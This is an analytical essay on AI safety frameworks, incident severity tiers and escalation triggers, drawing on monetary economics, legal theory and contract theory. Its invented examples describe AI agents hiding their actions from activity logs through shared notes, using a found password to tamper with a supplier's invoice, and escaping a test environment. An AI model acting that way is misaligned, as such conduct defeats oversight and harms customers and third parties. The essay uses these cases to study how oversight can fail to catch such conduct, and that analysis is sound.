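# Precommitted severity thresholds and novel AI failure types

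## Severity tiers, escalation triggers and the failures they leave out

A severity tier is one step on a fixed scale that ranks events or hazards by how bad they are. An escalation trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges someone to report, stop or call in a higher authority. Health agencies, financial supervisors and nuclear regulators have used both for decades. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems adopted them in 2023, when a few companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, the same year, and according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi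 and colleagues, 2026), the law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

All these documents specify in advance which dangers count, how severe each must be and what must then happen, but the systems they cover keep changing. A failure that nobody listed may set off no alarm, or the wrong one. Leaving more to the judgement of whoever is on duty is the alternative, but it also has drawbacks.

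### Three instruments under one name

Talk of "thresholds" for AI often runs together three instruments that apply to different things at different times.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place or halt. It applies to a model, usually before release, and is assessed through tests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI had placed no earlier model at that level. The finding required the company to strengthen its safeguards, whether or not anyone had been attacked.

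*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares thresholds based on computing power, risk and capabilities. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a limit on it can miss a small model with dangerous abilities. A limit on estimated risk comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can set one, such as a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such record, and the Forum cites the potential for unprecedented failures as one reason nobody can yet estimate the risk well. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

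Severity tiers for incidents apply to an event after it has happened. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish hazards, which are flawed conditions in a system, from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and harm events, which did cause harm. An incident scale has to specify which of these it ranks. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) do so through eight criteria, including a five-level severity scale, and sort each event into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". They applied the scheme to ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Ten cases they chose themselves can expose a weak point in a scheme, but cannot show how often it would matter.

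A legal duty to report is different again because it is an obligation to the state. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that SB 53 requires developers to disclose a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes a separate requirement to publish a transparency report before deploying a model. The legal definition of an incident may differ from the company's own, so an event can rank at the top of an internal scale and still fall outside the statute.

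Reporting systems also differ in purpose. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that few systems both produce lessons and hold companies accountable, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. California has not yet decided how it will triage the reports it receives.

### From a test result to a required action

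An if-then commitment requires a particular safeguard to be in place if a model has a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), in which a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological or chemical weapons. Karnofsky sets the tripwire at a model that can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The example assumes that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

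Testers cannot give novices a laboratory and the model to see whether they succeed in making a biological weapon, because success would mean a released weapon. Instead, they can set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, have human experts advise novices and turn the transcripts into test questions, or quiz the model on biology. A model that does badly on the quiz is probably far from the threshold, provided the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. Doing well shows little, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The developer must then run harder tests or act as if the model were close to the threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, or that further testing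 would show they had.

Under the "then" half of Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. A red team checks this by trying to break the safeguards. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get at them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements must not deploy the model or even keep it, which likely means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

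One reason to set thresholds and responses in advance is to allow time to prepare. Defences against weapons and cyber risks can take a long time to build, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so a company that waits for a positive test before starting work will start late. Karnofsky adds that people who disagree about whether the danger is two years away or twenty can still agree on what should follow if it arrives. Published thresholds also let outsiders hold a company to its commitments, and the Forum warns that without them, decisions about safeguards tend to become ad hoc.

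Commercial pressure also matters. In the week before a launch, a company has waiting customers and a competitor to answer, which it did not have when it wrote its rule. Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action, so that later temptation cannot change it. Voluntary frameworks do this only weakly, because the company that wrote the rule can rewrite it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and three revisions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions may be improvements, and a public record lets critics examine them. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and wanted regulation to back them up.

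He also acknowledged two weaknesses of such commitments. They suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many smaller incidents, and the risks that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of yet. He replies to the second point that the "then" can be useful even where the "if" was badly chosen. Strong security for model weights, for example, protects against many dangers, listed or not. This reply is fair but limited, because some listed danger must first have caused the company to put that security in place.

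### What counts as a novel failure

A novel failure is one of a type that the severity tiers did not include when they were written, whether or not it has happened before. A mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be unprecedented but not novel in this sense, because most frameworks cover biological weapons. A failure that researchers have discussed for years is novel to a company whose tiers don't include it. Howitt (2012) makes a similar point about emergency services in *Catastrophic Disasters*, arguing that novelty is subjective because an event can be new to the responders without being new to the world.

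Howitt, who developed these ideas with Herman Leonard at Harvard, traces novelty to three sources: an unprecedented kind of event, an extraordinary scale, or an unexpected combination of emergencies. LoBianco gives an example of each in a 2025 article for the Harvard Kennedy School. COVID-19 was a new disease that responders at first took for a more familiar kind of outbreak, which helped it spread. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 were a familiar hazard, but larger than any the agencies had prepared for. In Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami set off a nuclear disaster.

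Events larger than planned for, new types of event and combinations of known types make different demands on a fixed scale. A scale whose top tier has no upper limit will correctly rank a fire larger than any plan allowed for, but responders will run short of people and equipment. The scale may not rank a new type of event correctly. A combination falls somewhere between these cases, and is best treated as a new type when it needs a response that no single entry on the list prescribes.

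Preparing for known dangers may even make new ones harder to see. In *Novel Risks*, Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020) argue that routine risk management often prevents companies from recognising risks they have not met before, and Howitt observes that novelty is "easy to explain away" because it conflicts with what people already understand. Howitt and Leonard based their account largely on case studies of disasters, which can show how people misread new dangers but not how often they do. There are particular reasons to expect surprises from AI. Wei and Heim note that models can display new capabilities after deployment and so produce types of incident that nobody anticipated. Tests before release also fail to capture the risks of using a model in new domains and for new tasks.

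### Four ways a fixed scheme can miss

The ways a severity scale can miss a failure are easier to tell apart with an example. Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI agent, a model that carries out office tasks on a customer's computers. The company's incident scale has three tiers and applies from the day a model goes on sale.

| Tier | Incident | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty work that injures nobody and costs a customer less than $1 million | An engineer logs and repairs the fault |
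| 2 | Faulty work that injures someone or costs a customer $1 million or more | The head of safety decides within a day whether to restrict the model |
| 3 | The model helps someone to make a biological weapon, or enters a computer system without permission | Larkfield withdraws the model within an hour and informs the board |

A set of severity tiers may have no category for a new kind of failure. Suppose an engineer discovers that copies of an agent have been leaving one another notes in a shared folder, explaining how to keep their actions out of the customer's activity log. The engineer finds this alarming, but no tier fits, because the agents' work is good, they had permission to use the folder, and nobody has lost money. The outcome then depends on the scheme's default. In the scheme that Gomez and colleagues tested, the default for an event that meets none of the criteria is "discard".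 A severity scale can have a similar gap. On one five-level scale, psychological harm from chatbots reached no higher than Level 3 in any single category, although regulators had clearly treated it as severe, because the scale had no good description for distress or emotional dependence.

An incident can be put in the wrong tier even when the scale lists it. For example, the agent finds a password in a customer's files, uses it to log in to a supplier's server and alters an invoice there. The customer complains that the invoice is wrong, and an engineer files the complaint under Tier 1 and corrects the figure. Larkfield's scale lists exactly this event in Tier 3, so a longer list would not have helped. The engineer needed a reason to ask how the figure came to change. Emergency medicine calls this error under-triage, which means ranking a case as less urgent than it proves to be. Over-triage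 is the opposite error, as when Larkfield mistakes an authorised security exercise for an intrusion and withdraws a sound model.

Harms that each fall below a threshold can add up to a severe one. The agent makes a small, consistent error in tax forms, and 20,000 customers lose $300 each. Each complaint correctly goes in Tier 1, and Larkfield never adds up the losses, which total $6 million. Gomez and colleagues describe a real case, the non-consensual sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on their scale, but all of them together reach 4 or 5. European rules deal with this by requiring financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. Grouping works less well for a standing condition, a continuing harm spread over many people with no single event to report. If its mere presence counts as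 a trigger, the trigger is always active. Gomez and colleagues instead propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm, much as banks do with fraud losses.

*Misplaced trigger.* Two months before launch, a new version of the agent breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's server. Everyone at Larkfield knows that this is an intrusion and that intrusions belong in Tier 3, but the scale applies only to models on sale, so it requires no response. A trigger can also come too late by waiting for harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some of SB 53's incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". The theft of a model's weights now counts only once it has resulted in injury or similar damage. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a government to report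 even a single case of smallpox. Some AI developers have begun to run their checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This would be well before any decision to release the model.

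Only a missing category involves a novel failure by definition; the other misses also happen with known dangers. Novelty probably still makes those misses more likely, because a busy person filling in a form about an unfamiliar event will tend to choose the nearest entry. This limits how much companies can expect from the most obvious fix, a catch-all clause that lets or requires someone to escalate an event that meets none of the listed criteria. The engineer who found the notes in the shared folder could have used such a clause, but the engineer who corrected the invoice would never have looked for one.

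## The economic case for binding rules and for escape clauses

A company can relax its own safety rule in launch week without being greedy or careless. The rule may have been the best plan when the company wrote it, but keeping it may no longer look like the best choice at launch. Economists call this time inconsistency. They have studied it mostly in central banks, where people have long argued over whether to bind officials to a rule or give them discretion to do whatever seems best at the time.

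Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government would prefer nobody to build there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. People would stay away if they believed the government would never protect the houses, but they can work out that it will once the houses are standing. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. It made the best decision at each point and still got the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

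Milton Friedman had earlier argued for rules because policymakers know too little about when and how strongly their policies take effect. Kydland and Prescott showed that a rule can help even a well-informed policymaker who wants only what the public wants, because other people anticipate what the policymaker will do. Their main example is inflation. Workers and employers agree wages in advance, so a burst of unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment for a while. A central bank with discretion will be tempted to create that inflation. But workers and employers know this and build the inflation they expect into wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

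### When a fixed rule beats discretion

In the standard model, the public first forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ. A shock, ε, then hits the economy. Shocks average zero and have variance σ², which measures how widely they spread. The central bank sees the shock and chooses actual inflation, π. Output, measured from its normal level, is

y = π − πᵉ + ε

and the bank tries to minimise the loss

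π² + λ(y − k)²

Here k is the amount by which the bank would like output to exceed its normal level, so it measures the temptation to create surprise inflation. The weight λ is how much the bank cares about output compared with inflation.

Under the fixed rule π = 0, the public correctly expects no inflation. Output moves one for one with the shock, and the expected loss is λ(σ² + k²).

Under discretion, the bank takes the public's expectation as given and minimises its loss by choosing π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ). The public can do this calculation too. Averaging over all shocks, people conclude that they should expect inflation of λk, and on average they are right. Output comes to ε/(1 + λ), so the bank has softened the shock, but average output is no higher than under the rule. The expected loss is λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ). The fixed rule therefore has the lower loss whenever

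σ² < (1 + λ)k²

With λ and k both equal to 1, the expected losses are as follows.

| Variance of shocks (σ²) | Fixed rule | Discretion | Ideal flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The last column describes a bank that responds to each shock as it would under discretion, but has somehow bound itself never to pursue k. The loss under discretion is 1 higher than in this ideal case, however large the shocks are, because the bank is tempted to pursue k. The loss under the fixed rule is higher than the ideal by half of σ², because the bank does not respond to shocks. The fixed rule is therefore better than discretion when half of σ² is less than 1.

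Keeping the rule is hard even for a bank that knows the rule's value. Suppose λ and k are still 1 and no shock arrives. If the public expects zero inflation, the bank's loss is 1 if it keeps the rule and only 0.5 if it breaks the rule with inflation of one half. But once the public expects the bank to use its discretion, the loss rises to 2. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found the same order in a model with a slightly different loss. Cheating a trusting public gives the best result, followed by keeping the rule and then by discretion, but people soon stop trusting a bank that cheats.

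Barro and Gordon then asked whether the fear of losing that trust could replace formal enforcement. In their model, if a central bank cheats, the public expects the inflation that discretion would produce for one period. Because this punishment comes after the gain, the bank discounts it, so the threat can't sustain zero inflation but can sustain a looser rule. The more heavily the bank discounts the future, the looser the rule has to be. If it values next period's losses at 90 per cent of today's, their equations imply that the strictest rule it will keep allows about 5 per cent of the inflation that discretion would produce. If it values them at only 50 per cent, the figure is a third.

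### From inflation to a release decision

Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, can stand in for the central bank. Suppose Larkfield has promised not to release a new agent until outside testers have spent thirty days attacking it. Inflation, π, corresponds to how far Larkfield cuts the testing short, and πᵉ to how far others expect it to. The temptation, k, comes from waiting customers and a rival's launch date. The shock, ε, is new information, received after the promise, that affects how long Larkfield should wait. For example, Larkfield might learn that the agent it already sells has a dangerous flaw that the new one fixes, so each day of testing leaves customers exposed.

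On this reading, a developer should bind itself if it is under heavy commercial pressure and its situation is fairly predictable, and should keep its options open if it has little to gain from an early release and faces many surprises. Developers of the most capable models probably face both strong pressure and many surprises, because competition raises k and rapid technical change raises σ². Under the inequality, the choice depends on the ratio of σ² to k², but there is no agreed way to measure either for an AI company. Showing that AI is unpredictable or that companies are under pressure is therefore not enough to settle the choice between rules and discretion.

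The analogy is weakest on expectations. In the monetary model, discretion does harm because wage-setters act on what they expect the central bank to do. Rival developers might behave similarly. A company that expects Larkfield to cut its testing short may cut its own, leaving Larkfield with no lead and both companies with less-tested products. This is plausible, but the evidence on how AI companies respond to one another's safety policies is far weaker than the evidence on how wages respond to expected inflation.

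The central bank in the model also shares the public's aims. A developer keeps much of the profit from an early release while other people bear much of the risk, so the developer's discretion is likely to be worse for the public than the model implies. Squared losses also fit badly, because they treat excessive caution and excessive haste as equally bad and cannot represent a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Finally, the bank sees the shock accurately before it acts, whereas Larkfield learns about its agent from imperfect tests, interpreted by people who may want to launch.

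### Why an escape clause has to cost something

An escape clause suspends a rule in exceptional circumstances. For example, governments on the gold standard could stop converting their currency into gold during a crisis. Robert Flood and Peter Isard analysed such rules in 1989, and Suzanne Lohmann developed the idea in 1992. In one version, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss the banker, but doing so harms the government itself. The banker can therefore disregard the government's wishes in ordinary times, but gives way after an extreme shock, because the government would otherwise accept that harm and dismiss the banker.

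If invoking the clause carried no penalty, the bank would invoke it whenever it was tempted, and the result would be discretion. The penalty has to be high enough to deter the bank in ordinary times and low enough to let it act in an emergency. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, adds that the penalty must fall on the policymaker and not on society as a whole, as with a salary cut that goes back to the government's budget or a loss of political standing. For an AI company, this suggests penalizing the executives who waive a safeguard, perhaps through their pay, rather than customers or the public.

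Even a well-chosen penalty for breaking the rule can fail, because people's expectations affect how hard the rule is to keep. The standard model shows this with λ and k still equal to 1. If each period has an 80% chance of no shock, a 10% chance of a +3 shock and a 10% chance of a −3 shock, the expected loss is 2.8 under the fixed rule and 2.9 under discretion. With an escape clause, the bank may depart from zero inflation if it accepts a personal penalty of 1.

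If the public expects the bank to use the clause only after large shocks, the bank has no reason to use it in ordinary times, because doing so would reduce its loss by only about 0.6, less than the penalty for using the clause. The expected loss falls to 2.01, much lower than with a rule that has no clause or with no rule at all. If the public instead expects the bank to use the clause in ordinary times as well, wages rise to match, and keeping inflation at zero would hold output well below normal. Using the clause then reduces the bank's loss by about 2.2, more than the penalty, so the bank uses it nine times in ten, as the public expected. The expected loss is 3.13, higher than under either alternative.

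Raising the cost to 3 removes this danger. The bank then uses the clause only after a shock of −3, and the expected loss is 2.38. The bank loses some useful flexibility but still does better than under the fixed rule.

Obstfeld found the same pattern in a richer model of exchange rates. In one of his examples, the same penalty for devaluing can produce either a 13.5 per cent chance of devaluation in each period, which is better than a fixed rate, or a 44.6 per cent chance, which is worse. The worse outcome is least likely when the temptation to devalue is small and the policymaker is fairly reluctant to accommodate what people expect. Where the risk of that outcome is substantial, he suggests that a fixed rate with no escape clause may be best. He also doubts that anyone knows an economy well enough to set the penalty accurately. That doubt is stronger for AI companies, whose waivers have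 a much shorter history than devaluations, and it favours a penalty for waivers that errs on the high side.

Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the penalty for reneging is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. Similarly, a developer that expects a heavy penalty for abandoning a pause may never promise one. A developer can also withdraw a voluntary promise altogether, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment in 2026, so the penalties that make an escape clause work are easier to sustain in a law or a contract.

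### Discretion within limits

A rule can also combine commitment with flexibility without penalties, by removing the choices that temptation makes most dangerous and leaving people free to choose among the rest. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) examines which options a person should rule out in advance when they will later have to divide money between spending immediately and saving. The person does not yet know how great the need to spend will be, and nobody else will be able to verify it. The person does know that, when the time comes, spending will be more tempting than it should be.

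A person planning future spending should rule out no choices in advance if they will face no temptation, and all but one if they have no uncertainty about their needs. Amador and colleagues proved that when both temptation and uncertainty are present, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, provided there is some upper limit to how great the need can be. When need is above a certain level, the tempted person wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify. Allowing those choices adds no useful flexibility, so the plan should exclude them. The best minimum is stricter still, because commitment remains more valuable than flexibility when need is just below that level.

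A minimum is enough by itself only under a condition on how likely different levels of need are. If θ is the need to spend, f(θ) its probability density and β the weight that the tempted person gives to the future, with β = 1 meaning no temptation, the condition for a smooth density is

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

at every level of need below the point where the minimum starts to bind. When β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6. Roughly speaking, a level of need 1 per cent higher must not be more than 6 per cent less likely. Where the condition fails, the person can do better by also ruling out some choices in the middle of the range. Many common distributions satisfy it, and when temptation is slight, nearly all do.

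The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Under Amador and colleagues' formula, the best minimum binds in about 27 per cent of cases when β is 0.9, half when it is 0.8, and 86 per cent when it is 0.6. They apply the same reasoning to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, and conclude that a constitution should always cap spending.

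An AI developer is tempted mainly to release models too early, with too few safeguards. The equivalent of minimum saving would be a set of safeguards that nobody in the company may waive, with freedom to add more. Escape clauses and catch-all clauses both allow departures from the written list, but the developer's temptation is a reason to treat them differently. Someone who invokes an escape clause to release a model is doing what the developer is already tempted to do, and should face a penalty. An engineer who invokes a catch-all clause to stop a release is usually acting against that temptation. False alarms do harm, but a penalty for raising the alarm would mostly discourage people who already have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

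The result depends on outsiders being able to check the minimum. Safeguards have no common unit like the dollars in which a pension fund counts savings, and a company may meet a minimum on paper with red-teaming too brief to find much. The case for a fixed minimum is therefore stronger for measures an inspector can verify, such as where a company stores a model's weights, than for a general requirement that safeguards be adequate.

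### The Bank of England's 7 per cent threshold

In August 2013, the Bank of England made a promise with a numerical threshold and escape clauses. Its interest rate was 0.5 per cent, and the economy was recovering slowly from the financial crisis. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee said it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 per cent to 7 per cent. It hoped to reassure households and firms that it would not stop the recovery by raising rates too soon.

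The promise would lapse if any of three "knockout" conditions applied:

- the Committee thought it more likely than not that inflation in 18 to 24 months' time would be at least half a percentage point above its 2 per cent target
- the public's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer well anchored
- the Financial Policy Committee, a separate body within the Bank, judged that low interest rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means

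Naming these conditions in advance limited the Bank's grounds for escape, but the conditions imposed no penalty for escaping. The main harm would have been to the Bank's reputation. The Committee itself judged whether inflation and expectations met the conditions. Only the financial stability condition gave the decision to another committee, and Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, chaired both.

None of the knockouts ever applied, but the threshold failed anyway. The Bank's forecast implied that unemployment would take about three years to reach 7 per cent, but it was already 6.9 per cent in the three months to February 2014. The economy had grown faster than expected while output per worker had remained weak, so firms needed to hire more people. Wages were still rising slowly, which suggested that the economy had more room to grow than the unemployment rate implied.

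The Bank had replaced the promise on 12 February 2014, shortly before unemployment crossed the threshold. Its new guidance referred to spare capacity across the economy, which the Bank put at 1 to 1.5 per cent of output. The Bank said that there was scope to use this up before raising the rate, and that any increases would be gradual. It also began to publish forecasts for a wider range of economic indicators. Anyone could check the unemployment rate, but the new guidance relied on the Bank's judgement of a quantity that nobody can observe directly. The Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017.

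The episode supports the economic case for flexibility. A rule requiring the Bank to raise rates when unemployment reached 7 per cent would have forced it to act too early. The Bank avoided this because it had called the figure a threshold for reconsidering its policy, not a trigger for an increase. It is harder to say whether abandoning the threshold damaged the Bank's credibility. In June 2014, a member of parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend", but the complaint was about mixed signals on when rates would rise. The effect of abandoning the threshold also cannot be separated from that of the Bank's other statements that year using a single episode.

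The escape clauses were also incomplete. All three covered the danger that rates might stay low for too long. The Bank's officials knew a great deal about unemployment, but they did not include a clause for the possibility that it would fall quickly and stop being a good guide to the state of the economy, which happened within six months.

### Large shocks of a known kind

Shocks in these models can be any size, but their type is known in advance. The bank can see the shock, and knows how it affects output and how much inflation will offset it. The person in Amador and colleagues' model doesn't know how much money they will need in the future, but knows they will have to decide how much to spend. Unemployment's failure as a guide in 2013 was a harder kind of surprise, because it changed what the threshold meant. An engineer who finds AI agents leaving each other notes about avoiding a log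 may not know what to measure.

Such an event does not necessarily favour discretion, even if the shock is very large, because discretion in the standard model reduces the harm from shocks only when the bank recognises them and responds correctly. When σ² is 4, discretion has an expected loss of 4 and the fixed rule one of 5. If the bank cannot see the shock, it still gives in to temptation but no longer reduces the harm. The loss under discretion then rises to 6, above the fixed rule's 5, so the fixed rule becomes the better choice.

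## Legal and contract theory on events no rule foresaw

Models of central banks account for large surprises, but not for unknown kinds of surprise. Judges have always had to decide cases that no legislator imagined, and economists who study contracts have asked how much two parties lose when they cannot describe future events in advance. Their answers bear on how to write a trigger for a type of failure that nobody has foreseen.

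### Rules, standards and how often a case comes up

Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while whoever applies a standard settles its content afterwards, case by case. In an example from Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), a police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles an hour only has to measure speeds, but an officer ordered to "ensure safe driving" must also decide what safe driving is.

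Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends mainly on how often the question will come up. With a rule, someone works out what the law should require once, in advance, while a standard leaves that work to be done in each case. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. Both cost 110 in total at ten cases, and the rule is cheaper only above ten. Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law should be. A rule can be a single number or run to many pages of exceptions, so some complaints that rules are crude are complaints about short rules.

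A detailed rule can be worth writing for a rare AI failure if the failure is severe enough. Otherwise, failures that are rare and unlike one another seem to call for standards, because a rule written for one may never apply again. For an event that happens once, the rule in the example costs 81 more than the standard. If the event would do 10,000 of harm, the rule is worth writing as long as clear instructions reduce that harm by 1 per cent. A developer therefore has good reason to write detailed rules for an attack with a biological weapon, even if it never expects to use them, but it cannot write them for a failure that nobody has thought of.

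Standards also give poor warning of what they require. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that people who must take "reasonable care" may learn what that meant only when a court finds they failed to take it. An AI company that promises to escalate "serious" failures may never face a court. Its own staff decide what is serious, sometimes in launch week, when time inconsistency makes the convenient reading most tempting.

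Hart describes a compromise in which a legislature sets a general standard, such as safe systems of work, and an expert body writes specific rules for each industry after an inquiry. Penalties need not apply until the rules exist. Companies then get warning and are not left to interpret the standard themselves, but the expert body can still write rules only for failures it knows about. Sherwin cites research suggesting that judges who make rules while resolving a concrete dispute are prone to several cognitive biases. A company that rewrites its severity tiers after one alarming incident could make the same mistakes.

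### Vehicles in the park

Hart's best-known example is a ban on taking vehicles into a park. The ban clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture, and argued that careful drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. Lawmakers who never thought about toy cars also never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's enjoyment, so asking what they intended does not help.

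Larkfield's top tier, which covers an agent that enters a computer system without permission, has the same problem. Suppose a customer gives the agent a password for one task, and a week later the agent uses it for another. On Hart's account, the engineer should compare this with a clear case of intrusion and ask whether it is similar enough in the respects that matter. The engineer can give reasons for the answer but still has to make a choice. Fixing the meaning of "permission" for every future case would avoid that choice, but it would mean deciding those cases without knowing anything about them. Comparison helps less when an event resembles nothing on the list, as with the agents that left one another notes about avoiding the activity log.

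Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged Hart's view of the clear cases as well. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Schauer recounts Fuller's example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but few people would think the park's ban on vehicles should keep out the memorial.

Schauer accepts that rules misfire in this way and defends following them anyway. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. If officials could correct every such error, they would be applying the purpose behind the rule instead of the rule itself, and the age limit would be only advice. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* and in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he argues that rules allocate power. A good judge may do better by ignoring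 a rule in a particular case, but someone still has to decide who may ignore it.

If officials may depart from a rule when it is wrong, in practice they will depart from it when they think it is wrong. Suppose a release rule gives the wrong answer in 5 cases out of 100. A manager who may override it corrects four of those errors, but also overrides it wrongly in 10 of the other 95 cases. The manager therefore raises the total number of errors from 5 to 11. A better manager or a worse rule would change the result. Schauer also describes an intermediate approach, in which officials decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits.

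Extending a rule to something it omits is also hard to justify. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. A doorkeeper who admits a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who uses the sign to turn away bears and pigs. People may also infer that anything missing from a list was left out on purpose. An engineer who treats the agents' notes as an intrusion is like the doorkeeper who turns away a bear, and a colleague can fairly object that the severity scale does not mention notes.

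A catch-all clause answers this objection because it is what Schauer calls a jurisdictional rule, one that settles who may decide but not what they should decide. He adds that the contrast between narrowing and widening a rule depends on which errors one considers worse. For a developer tempted to release too early, this again favours making the list easier to widen than to narrow.

### Contracts about payoffs

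Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if it takes less account of how the future turns out than the parties would like. This may happen because a court cannot check some facts, because writing every possibility into the contract would cost too much, or because the parties cannot foresee or describe some events. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this last obstacle need not leave the parties worse off.

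In the simplest example, a seller will supply a good that nobody can yet describe. The right good will be worth a known amount to the buyer, and any other good will be worth nothing. The parties agree that the seller will describe a good later, and the buyer will then either accept it and pay the known amount or refuse it and pay nothing. This gives the seller a reason to offer the right good, even though the contract does not describe it.

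Such a contract is harder to write when only the parties know what the good is worth. Maskin's solution is to have them report its value and let each challenge the other's report. Suppose the buyer reports a value of 60 when the true value is 100. The seller can challenge by offering the good at 80. A buyer who valued the good at 60 would refuse, but this buyer gains by accepting, which reveals the lie. The buyer pays a fine when challenged, and a seller whose challenge fails pays twice as much. If the fines are large enough, the buyer does best to tell the truth and the seller to challenge only false reports.

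According to the irrelevance theorem, parties who can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs can, under certain conditions, do as well as if they could describe every event in advance. They write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

Renegotiation can undermine this scheme. The fine for a failed challenge must go to a third party, because otherwise the buyer would gain by making a valid challenge fail. But the buyer and seller would both rather split the money than give it away. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model that gives incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Maskin, the model assumes that parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, and it contains so many possible states that these mechanisms are no better than no contract. He responds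 that their argument also requires the parties to be indifferent to risk. If they dislike risk, a large gamble with an average payment of zero can punish one without rewarding the other.

Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. This is a serious limitation for AI because, as the Frontier Model Forum noted, nobody can yet estimate the risk well. Maskin and Tirole also assume that both parties learn what has happened, but a developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. Fines are also limited to what a company owns, which may be worth far less than the harm from a catastrophe.

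Another of Maskin and Tirole's examples shows why forecasting payoffs may not be enough. A worker makes a widget that turns out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not. Nobody cares about the colour for its own sake, but it reveals the worker's effort perfectly. If the parties foresaw the colours, they could tie pay to them. Otherwise, they must tie pay to the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck. People can use this kind of evidence only if they described it beforehand. Many early warnings from AI systems may be similar, because a near miss harms nobody but can reveal a great deal about how careful the developer was.

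### Triggers based on harm and triggers based on type

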